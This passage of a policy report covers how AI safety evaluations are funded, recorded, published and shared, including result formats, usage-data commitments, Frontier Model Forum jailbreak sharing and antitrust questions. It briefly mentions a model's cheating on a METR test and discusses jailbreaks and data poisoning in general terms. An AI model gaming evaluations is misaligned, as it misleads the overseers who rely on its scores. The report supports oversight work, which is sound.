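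Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged the programme worth having, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but said it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. METR's freedom to set priorities at OpenAI is valuable, but it applies to only one training run. METR can look more widely at Anthropic, where no other evaluator has terms as good as METR's.

Wider access doesn't guarantee a good assessment either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Six people working inside a company can find things they would never find through an API, but another team can't easily check their work without similar access.

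### Who accepts credits or payment

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either direct payment or help with the cost of using its models, such as API credits, though some decline it. The company says that payment never depends on the results.

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funders include foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. However, METR discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that several companies provide free access even when METR isn't evaluating their models. Free credits might influence a tester's judgment, but METR now has enough money to buy at least some of them itself.

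Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the compute and supplies the devices and office space. OpenAI also provides Apollo with the compute and tools needed for the tests. An embedded assessor can hardly avoid relying on the company's compute, because an unreleased model runs only on the company's systems.

Epoch AI does accept payment from AI companies. Google DeepMind and xAI have commissioned it to evaluate their models, and OpenAI commissioned it to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and it spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and chip companies. Anthropic's criteria for independence would rule out an evaluator that holds shares in the company it evaluates.

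Goodfire is the least like an outside auditor. Its researchers use its platform to help OpenAI improve its training, which Mowshowitz thought looked much like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

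## Publishing safety test results and usage data in a common format

Anyone can read a published test result, including a regulator with no computing budget, whereas only a few testers can work inside an AI company. Publishing also costs the company little, because it has already paid for the test. But companies and researchers report results in so many different ways that readers often can't compare two models, or even two tests of the same model. A common format has existed since February 2026, and contributors have converted about 230,000 results into it, though very few of those came directly from AI companies.

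### Why scores for the same test differ

Meta's model LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 percent on MMLU, a test made up of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. One harness gave a point if the letter of the right answer was the model's most probable next word. The other compared the probabilities of the full text of each answer. A model can favour the letter B and still assign a higher probability to the wording of answer C, so the two methods don't measure quite the same thing. The harnesses also worded the prompt slightly differently.

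IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that nominally identical tests can give scores as much as 20 points apart.

Safety tests are especially sensitive to the number of attempts. Suppose a model gives in to a harmful request with probability p each time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then:

1 − (1 − p)^k

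If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A company that tries each request once could therefore correctly publish a rate of 1 percent, while an outside tester who tries each request a hundred times could correctly publish 63 percent for the same model. Tools also affect results, since a model that can search the web may complete a task that it would otherwise fail. Scoring can affect them even more, as it did when METR had to decide whether to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success.

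Even a careful rerun with the same harness can give different results. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a harness developed at Stanford, and compared the new scores with the official ones question by question. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92 percent of the scores matched, and random variation in how the models generate text probably explains the rest. On another test, the two runs used different questions because of a change in how the software ordered its data. On a third, the official answers from a model called Pythia were all blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers that scored a little higher. Blank answers would be a worse problem in a safety test, because a blank answer to a harmful request looks like a refusal.

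### The Every Eval Ever format

Every Eval Ever is a common format for test results and a public database of results in that format. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, launched it in February 2026. Each record covers one run of a test on one model and lists who produced the result, which model they tested, the settings they used, the scores and, optionally, the model's answer to each question.

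Here is a simplified record for an invented safety test, in which an outside tester sent a model 1,000 harmful requests and the model helped with 30:

| Field | Sample entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | 0.2.2 | The version of the format |
| `evaluation_id` | harmful-requests/examplelab/model-x/1781000000 | A unique name for this run |
| `retrieved_timestamp` | 1781000000 | When the tester created the record (9 June 2026, in seconds since 1970) |
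| `source_metadata` | evaluation_run, third_party | An outsider ran the test and didn't copy the score from a paper |
| `eval_library` | Inspect AI, with its version number | The harness |
| `model_info` | examplelab/model-x, through the company's API | The model and how the tester reached it |
| `evaluation_name` | Harmful requests | The test |
| `source_data` | other | The questions come from a private data set |
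| `metric_config` | From 0 to 1, lower is better | How to read the score |
| `score_details` | 0.03, standard error 0.0054, 1,000 samples | The result and its uncertainty |
| `generation_config` | Temperature 1, at most 2,000 tokens | Temperature controls how random the answers are |
| `additional_details` | Safeguards on, one attempt per request | Anything the format has no field for |

Without the "lower is better" entry, readers could easily mistake 0.03 for a terrible score, as it would be on a mathematics test. The standard error gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.9 to 4.1 percent, so if a second model helped with 40 of the 1,000 requests instead of 30, the difference could easily be due to chance.

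Contributors don't have to fill in every field, because the coalition decided that an incomplete record was better than none. The format shows which settings are missing. It also comes with converters that automatically translate the output of three common harnesses, including Inspect AI, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. A company that uses one of these harnesses could produce records with little extra work.

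Software checks each submission for missing required fields, data of the wrong type and values that the format doesn't allow. It flags likely duplicates without rejecting them, and a maintainer then reviews the submission. Neither step can establish that a score is true, and an invented result in the right format could pass the software checks. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so a contributor who finds a mistake either adds a corrected record that links to the old one or marks the old one as retracted. Both of LLaMA's MMLU scores can therefore stay in the database, where readers can see that they came from different harnesses.

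By 4 May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and its results had originally come in 31 formats. About 71 percent of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. The database lists Google DeepMind, Amazon Science and ByteDance's Seed team as the source of 385 results together, less than 0.2 percent of all results. Company researchers may also have produced some of the results from papers.

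The records also often omit details about how the model was run. About 98 percent don't identify the platform that ran it, although the same model can behave differently on different platforms. On average across the 31 formats, only 23 percent of results include the temperature setting.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning every test in the database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, and they consider the lower figure unrealistic. Even $370,000 is modest for 230,000 results, because the estimate is for tests with short questions and answers. The same amount would pay for only about six of the $62,000 agent tests in the earlier example. Sharing agent test results would therefore save other researchers far more money per result than sharing question-and-answer scores.

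### Evaluation Cards

A ministry official who finds that a record has no temperature may not know whether that matters. Evaluation Cards, from the same coalition, interpret the records for such readers. As Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, explain, each card combines results from Every Eval Ever with information about the model and a description of the benchmark. It then answers four questions:

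- Are the settings complete enough for somebody else to rerun the test?
- How much of the expected documentation exists?
- Did the developer or an outsider report the score?
- Do scores from different sources agree, and if not, which settings differed?

The cards list missing settings by name for researchers and describe them for other readers in a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." They don't grade models or companies, unlike the safety scorecards that some non-profits publish.

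They also show what a score refers to. For example, a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" is actually for MATH-500, a smaller set of 500 problems, and comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results. Of these, 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. Results from tests of agents never included information about the agent's plan and limits. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing to check it against. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent.

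These findings probably overstate the problem somewhat. A program that copies scores from a paper's main table can miss a temperature setting in the appendix, and the card will then list it as missing. The 5 percent threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a test with 100 questions, a model that gets about 80 right can easily score five points higher or lower on the next run. Still, a regulator who has to search an appendix for each setting can't compare many models.

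### Item-level data and OpenEval

An average can hide the failures that matter most. In the sample record, the model helped with 30 of 1,000 harmful requests. Suppose 50 of the requests were in Swahili and 25 of the 30 failures were among them. The model would then have failed on half of the Swahili requests and about 0.5 percent of the others. A health ministry in Tanzania would need to know that, but the score of 0.03 doesn't show it.

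Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that testers should by default publish item-level data, meaning the model's answer to each question, wherever law and ethics allow. They point out that every test already produces this data but that testers usually throw it away after calculating the average. To show that collecting it is feasible, they built OpenEval, a database that now has more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

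Researchers have used models' results on individual questions to check the tests themselves. For each question in a sample from MMLU, they correlated models' results on that question with their results on all the other questions. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a good question, so the correlation should be high. It was 0.84 for one question but close to zero or negative for two others, on which some of the better models did worse than weaker ones. Such a question may be ambiguous, or its answer key may be wrong.

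A second check found a problem with what a test measures. One part of bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, is supposed to measure simple deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right. The groups matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name. A safety test could have the same flaw if, for example, models refused every request that contained the word "bomb", and only item-level data would reveal it.

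Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that publication takes work, mainly conversion, quality control and uploading. But the company doesn't have to run the model again, so publishing the results takes few resources compared with the test itself. Pooling the data takes more, because somebody has to coordinate contributors and maintain the storage for years. A company could also provide that coordination and storage in kind.

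### What a safety audit needs beyond a score

Every Eval Ever was designed for tests in general, and its main fields don't give an auditor enough information to judge a model's safety.

The record has to give the exact version of the model. Companies often update a model without changing its name, so a score from March may not apply to the version customers use in June. The record also has to state whether the safeguards were on during the test. The format has no top-level field for this, so the sample lists it under additional details. Ideally a company would publish two records, one with safeguards and one without.

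The testers' effort matters most when they find nothing. If a tester makes n independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A score of zero is therefore compatible with a success rate of about 3 percent after 100 attempts, or 0.03 percent after 10,000. This calculation assumes that real attackers are no more skilled than the testers, so the record should also include the testers' hours, budget, expertise and access.

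Incidents differ from test results as evidence because they usually happen after safety testing. An incident's entry would need a date, the model version, what went wrong and what the company changed. It would also need some measure of use, since five incidents in a thousand conversations are far more worrying than five in a million.

Two other proposals cover parts of this. Audit Cards, from 2025, record who the auditors were, what access they had and who reviewed their work. STREAM, also from 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, beginning with chemical and biological ones. Reuel and colleagues include both in a comparison of reporting tools and note that neither provides a format for the data from each run. An auditor would benefit from having the context from Audit Cards or STREAM attached to an Every Eval Ever record.

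### What has to stay private

Some test material would be harmful to publish. A detailed question about growing a dangerous virus could help a criminal, and a model's full answer could help more. A working method for getting past a safeguard could also help criminals, at least until the company has fixed the weakness.

Other questions are harmless but lose their value once they are public. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question and its answer can end up in the training data, and later models may then answer it correctly from memory. This problem, called contamination, is the main objection to item-level release.

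Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy doesn't prevent contamination and makes it harder to detect. If everyone knows which questions belong to a test, developers can filter them out of the training data, and outsiders can check whether they did. Testers can also hold some questions back, give the full set only to verified researchers, or publish it after a delay. These measures work well for ordinary tests, because publishing retired questions does no harm. They don't work as well for dangerous material, since instructions for making a weapon are still dangerous after a delay.

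For dangerous tests, a company could publish the overall record and, for each question, only its general category, language and score. Every Eval Ever also has a field for a hash, a short code that software computes from the question and the reference answer. Two testers with the same question and reference answer would get the same code, so they could confirm the match without publishing the text. But the format's item-level file requires the question itself, so testers would have to enter a placeholder until the coalition adds an option for redacted questions. Companies can share some of what they withhold in confidence with each other or with government testers.

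### What companies publish now

Companies describe most of their own safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and can run to more than a hundred pages. A good system card is often the best public source on a model, with details of safeguards and failures that no database has. But each company chooses its own tests and layout, so anyone comparing two models has to copy the numbers by hand and work out whether the tests were the same.

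Companies' own reports also seem to leave out more of the settings than outsiders' reports do. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records included 16.6 percent of the settings needed to rerun the test, and the developers' included none. Again, some settings may be in a document that the database doesn't cover. Companies could remove that doubt by publishing an Every Eval Ever file with each system card. Hugging Face already lets contributors display such results on a model's page, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*.

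Under the Hiroshima AI Process, companies report on their practices rather than their models. The G7 countries started the process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected and published companies' reports on how they follow the code. The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, including how a company identifies risks, handles incidents and labels content made by AI.

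*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one focused on specific models. Some organisations wrote as developers and others as users of somebody else's AI, and several marked questions as not applicable.

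The reports were hard to compare largely because the OECD had left the questions open, so that both large firms and those with fewer than ten employees could take part. Bogen and colleagues found that this flexibility attracted a variety of organisations, and that writing a report helped some of them to coordinate internally. But they also found uncertainty about who the reports were for, and recommended stronger checks on the information. A separate University of Tokyo study found that participants objected to the idea of ranking or scoring the reports.

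Version 2.0 of the OECD's Hiroshima AI reporting framework is open to a wider range of organisations than the first version. *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes yes/no questions with optional space for an explanation, and tells companies to leave out confidential data. It estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete. Yes/no answers are easier to count, but a company that tests its models for a month and one that tests them for an afternoon can both answer yes. The framework is most useful for finding out which practices are common. A regulator who wants to know how safe a particular model is will also need test records.

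### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, AI companies promised to publish information about how people use their models and to improve tests in more languages. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven signatories to these New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

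The first commitment is to publish "anonymised and aggregated insights" into real-world use, in the words of India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, quoted in Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi*. The companies are due to do this by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and governments are supposed to use the insights for policy on jobs, skills and the economy. The second commitment is to strengthen evaluations across languages, cultures and practical uses, especially in the global South. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework.

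Both commitments are voluntary, and neither requires a common format. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* describes them as preserving flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methods. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was a good sign "there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, complained that child safety, national security and loss of control had been left out.

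### How companies study usage without exposing users

Some signatories were publishing usage studies before the summit. Anthropic described its method for aggregating conversations, called Clio, in 2024. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary without names or other private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title, such as "help with job applications". The system discards groups that come from too few users or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see only the groups and their sizes.

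OpenAI, working with the economist David Deming and others, took a similar approach in a 2025 study of ChatGPT use. Software sorted messages into categories without any researcher reading them. More than 70 percent of the messages on consumer accounts were unrelated to work.

Results like these are as hard to compare as test scores, because companies count different things. Suppose a person has one 20-message conversation about a spreadsheet for work and asks five questions about cooking, each in a separate one-message conversation. Work makes up about 17 percent of this person's use if the company counts conversations, but 80 percent if it counts messages. Two companies with identical customers could therefore publish very different figures. To make their studies comparable, the signatories would have to agree at least on a unit, a list of categories, a period, and whether to include business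 customers, who often use models through an API.

Removing small groups protects users but also removes some of what governments most need to know. If a company reports only groups with at least 1,000 users, the results will omit a language with 800 users and rare kinds of misuse, such as attempts to make a weapon. The company could keep some small languages in the results by combining several months of data or grouping related languages. Misuse is better covered in separate incident reports, since a study of jobs and skills isn't designed to find it.

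Thresholds alone don't guarantee privacy. If a company publishes a total for a country and then a total for the same country without one town, anyone can subtract one from the other to find the town's total. Companies can prevent this by adding a little random noise to each number or by checking new tables against those they have already released.

### Tests in more languages

The second New Delhi commitment could help with the gap in non-English safety tests, but the existing tests are a weak starting point. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Research review which found that many languages with millions of speakers are covered by only one benchmark. Many tests are also translated from English, so a health test may include few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India and rarer in much of the West.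 To avoid this problem, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, worked with Indian community health workers on a set of tests called Samiksha. The health workers knew which words patients use and how long they want answers to be.

Bhatia and colleagues want outsiders to run more of the tests, and companies to regularly publish detailed data from their own tests. They also want companies to tell the communities that helped them what has improved. Without these steps, they warn, the commitment could become a formality.

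The signatories do not seem to have published anything jointly so far, although the usage data is not due for months. Around the time of the summit, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Several signatories also joined the September commitment on language data. The next Hiroshima review, which will cover reports the OECD received by 1 September 2026, may show some progress.

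New editions of existing usage studies would technically meet the first commitment, but they wouldn't show that the commitment had changed anything. The second is easier to check. Each company could run its tests with the safeguards on and the same number of attempts in each language, then publish an Every Eval Ever record for every language it tests. A ministry could then see within minutes whether anyone had tested the model in the ministry's own language.

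## Exchanging confidential safety information

When publishing safety information would do harm, a company can still share it confidentially with other companies, a government, or a trusted intermediary that pools data from several companies and removes their names. Six leading developers have told one another about weaknesses in their models since 2025, and a few governments also receive confidential information. Airlines and carmakers use independent intermediaries, but AI companies don't seem to have one yet.

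### Who can see what the public can't

Besides dangerous answers and unpublished test questions, companies withhold details about their security and training runs. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them. Competitors could infer when to expect a new model, and roughly how capable it will be, from the dates and computing budget of its training run.

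At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to give "trusted actors", such as their home governments, the details they couldn't publish. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that a company could tell the public that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government which security level it has reached and how. Belfield expects sharing this information to cost little compared with a training run, since the company already has it.

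The best recipient depends on the information. Another AI company can act on a warning fastest because its own model may have the same weakness. A government can alert banks and hospitals, but it might also use the information to investigate the company that shared it. An intermediary can spot patterns that no single company would see, if enough companies contribute.

Governments already learn some of this by testing models. The British AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which the institute's specialists look for ways around the companies' safeguards. The tests show the companies what to fix and the government how well the safeguards hold up.

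### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main arrangement between companies is an agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the AI Safety Fund, signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

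- **Weaknesses in models**, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the training data).
- **Threats to models**, such as who is trying to break into them or manipulate them, and by what means.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as signs that a model could help to make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act without human control.

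Only the members receive the information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and detecting misuse. A company that learns of a jailbreak of a competitor's model may therefore train its own model to resist it, but may not use the information to win the competitor's customers.

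The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, states that members had exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for requests that could come from a legitimate scientist or an attacker. According to the May brief, the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

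That is plausible, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. But neither document includes figures. The Forum could publish how many warnings members sent, how many of the six sent at least one, and how long the others took to fix the problem. These numbers wouldn't help an attacker, and they would show whether all six contribute or some mostly receive warnings.

The Forum plans to try sharing information with other leading developers and is exploring ways to share it with governments. For now, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and all the smaller developers are outside the agreement. A health ministry that runs Meta's downloadable model on its own computers is also outside it, although a jailbreak would work just as well on the ministry's copy.

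### Sharing, reporting and responding

The May brief also separates three activities that people often confuse:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time, ideally before anything goes wrong | After a serious incident, by a deadline | As soon as the company discovers the incident |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments inform one another | A company informs a public authority, usually because the law requires it | The company's own teams, with outside help if they need it |
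| Purpose | To learn and to prevent harm | To let the authority oversee the industry | To contain the harm and recover from it |
| Example | A company warns others about a new jailbreak | The company reports that a criminal used the jailbreak to cause serious harm | Engineers block the jailbreak and suspend the criminal's account |

The agreement covers only the first column. In slides for a workshop two days after the brief, the Frontier Model Forum said it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

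The brief warns that the activities can interfere with one another. If a company that told the Forum about a near miss also had to notify a regulator, its lawyers would advise it to tell nobody. The Forum therefore wants reporting rules to cover a narrow, precisely defined set of incidents and to leave near misses to voluntary sharing. A narrow definition also benefits the Forum's members, who would have to file the reports. Without narrowing the definition, a law could solve the problem by stating that taking part in voluntary sharing neither creates nor removes a duty to report.

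### Copied models

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together through the Forum to counter distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but the American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling theirs on an industrial scale, through accounts that hide who is behind them. The FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington national security think tank, says the companies announced the cooperation, while Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026) attributes the news to unnamed sources.

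The safety argument is that the copy has many of the original's abilities but may lack its safeguards. If the copier publishes the weights, nobody can monitor users or withdraw the model. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that American models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. A longer lead would give defenders more time to repair their systems before criminals have models of similar ability.

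However, the companies also lose customers to the copies, many of which are cheaper or free. The shrinking lead is weak evidence of how much distillation matters, because Chinese developers also do their own research. Curbing distillation could also leave the African researchers who use DeepSeek's cheaper models with fewer good models they can afford.

The cooperation therefore serves both safety and commerce, and the balance depends on what the companies share. Patterns that identify networks of fake accounts help against fraudsters and hackers as well as copiers, though companies would have to protect innocent customers' data. An agreement on whom to refuse as a customer would do more for the companies' revenue. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, recommended to a Senate committee that efforts against distillation focus on measures, such as sharing intelligence about attackers, that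 also help against other threats.

So far the companies may not have shared much of either kind. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that, because of competition law, members had been cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation and had not yet talked about countermeasures.

### Competition law, trade secrets and liability

Competition law, or antitrust law in the United States, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition. A warning about a jailbreak contains no prices and probably causes no legal difficulty. A warning about a dangerous capability is riskier because it can reveal how good a competitor's next model will be. An agreement to delay a release is riskier still, because companies that hold back a product together are limiting supply, and American courts can treat that as illegal without considering the reasons for it.

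Belfield points out that publishing commercially sensitive information, or giving it to a government, shouldn't raise this problem. The concern is with private exchanges between competitors. A company can reduce the risk by sharing only what is necessary or by going through a third party.

According to Just Security, staff at leading developers often say privately that their lawyers' caution is a central reason they don't cooperate more. In late 2024 the US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask for an official opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

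Antitrust law may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that companies already have several ways to work together on safety. The Forum's members exchanged jailbreaks for a year without an antitrust exemption. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of policy revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been cooperating on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Fear of antitrust law is a good explanation for companies' reluctance to coordinate releases, but it doesn't explain well why they would keep quiet about a weakness in a safeguard.

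Cybersecurity companies had similar fears. In 2014 the US authorities said that antitrust law should not prevent the legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. That statement didn't prevent private lawsuits, so in 2015 Congress passed a law exempting such sharing. The law doesn't cover most of the new risks from AI, and its future is uncertain. In June 2026, ArcaMax reported that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency were holding up a long-term renewal. The Trump administration also planned a centre through which AI companies could share information about threats with one another and the government, but in February an official said there was no timetable for it, according to FDD.

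The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would extend the 2015 approach to AI. It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance in good faith to reduce specified risks, such as help with weapons, loss of human control, and theft or copying by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bill defines assistance to include software, hardware, data and staff, so it would also cover most in-kind gifts between AI companies.

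A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that its purpose was safety and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action served other ends. That would be harder to prove for work against distillation, which also protects revenue. Recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information, and the exemption for sharing wouldn't cover exchanging prices or costs.

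The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so the public might never learn that competitors had agreed to hold a model back. The department could still ask a court to block an agreement that it could show was likely to increase the risks overall. Just Security considers abuse highly unlikely under these conditions, but its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

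Coordinated delay has met the most resistance. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was speaking days after Anthropic's chief executive had called for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). That month, Gold (2026) reported on an attempt to pass an exemption as part of a larger law in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The administration later took a similar view to Ferguson's (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Congress could avoid most of this dispute by protecting the exchange of information and leaving delays for a separate bill. Even with an American exemption, companies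 would still have to follow EU competition law in Europe.

Trade secrets are easier to handle. A company can lose legal protection for a secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to guard it, so it needs a confidentiality agreement before sharing the secret. US freedom-of-information law exempts confidential business information that companies give to the government. Toner argued that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that would help governments and the public reduce risks.

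Liability is a harder problem because a written warning to competitors is evidence that the company knew about a weakness. If a customer later suffers harm and sues, the customer's lawyers can ask for the warning and argue that the company took too long to act on it. The July bill wouldn't help because it protects companies only against antitrust claims.

### How airlines and carmakers pool their data

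US airlines have better protection. Federal law limits what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may disclose of the safety information that airlines supply voluntarily. FAA rules also bar the agency from using flight-recorder data from approved voluntary programmes in enforcement cases, except those involving crimes or deliberate acts.

In 2007, the FAA and the airlines built a shared system on this basis called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). More than 40 airlines, which operate nearly all commercial flights by US carriers, contribute recorder data and their pilots' reports of mistakes and near misses. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, removes identities, combines the data and looks for risks. A board from government and industry oversees the work. An airline can compare its rate of badly judged approaches with the average,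 but it can't see another airline's rate.

ASIAS can find hazards that look like isolated events to any one airline. In an often-cited case, analysts noticed a cluster of ground-proximity warnings near San Francisco Bay, and the FAA changed the minimum altitudes that controllers use there. The number of accidents the system has prevented is difficult to estimate because fatal crashes of US airliners were already rare when it began.

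Finding a pattern is also no use unless someone acts on it. An airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. Using data that existed before the crash, federal investigators then counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an aeroplane and a helicopter had come close to each other near the airport.

Carmakers adopted a similar design in 2018 with the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). MITRE also runs PARTS, and the US road safety regulator is a partner. The companies tell MITRE which safety features each car has, and MITRE matches the cars with police reports of crashes. A 2022 study of 47 million cars from eight companies found that automatic emergency braking, combined with a collision warning, reduced crashes into the vehicle in front by 49 percent. It found no significant benefit from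 the version designed to detect pedestrians. A 2025 study of 98 million cars found that this version reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by 9 percent.

A carmaker has little reason to publish evidence that a feature it advertises may not work, but the partnership could publish such evidence in its first pedestrian result because the figures were averages for all eight companies.

### Hiding the source among six companies

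AI companies could copy much of this, starting with an intermediary that they don't control. The Forum handles its members' secrets, but it also depends on those members for money. The companies could also ask for the protection airlines have against being punished for what they disclose voluntarily, though a regulator would sensibly exclude deliberate violations, as the FAA does.

Anonymity would be much harder to copy. When one of 40 airlines reports a problem, each of the others has 39 candidates for the source. A member of the Forum has only five, and one detail may identify the source. For example, if the report concerns a model with downloadable weights, the member can rule out several of the five.

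Averages can also reveal confidential information. Each of six contributors can subtract its own figure from the total and work out the average of the other five. If only three contribute, any two can calculate the third's exact figure by sharing their own figures with each other.

US competition authorities once had a test for such exchanges. They wrote it for health care, but other industries also followed it. A third party had to run the exchange, the figures had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, none with more than a quarter of the total. The authorities withdrew the test in 2023, but it is still a useful yardstick. Six AI companies would barely meet the minimum, and one with very heavy traffic could exceed the 25 percent limit. Companies would also need to hear about a jailbreak far sooner than the three-month delay allows.

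An intermediary could share weaknesses in safeguards without naming the source by testing the models itself. A company would send the intermediary a new jailbreak, and the intermediary would try it on every member's model and tell each member privately whether its own model was vulnerable. This wouldn't work for dangerous capabilities, because members could usually guess that the report came from the company with the most advanced model. A government is a better recipient for those reports.

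PARTS also has the advantage of an outside record of harm. The police record crashes and which cars were involved, whether or not carmakers want them to. No comparable record links harm from AI to the version of the model that contributed to it, so an AI pool would depend mostly on what the companies noticed and chose to report.

### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Sometimes a company and a tester can get a result without exchanging their secrets at all. They run the test in a secure enclave, whose contents even the owner of the computer can't read. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic tried this in 2024:

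1. Each side stored its secret, the model or the test questions, on its own server, along with a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test using only the fakes.
3. Both sides read the code and approved it, along with rules on how the test could use the secrets and who would get the results.
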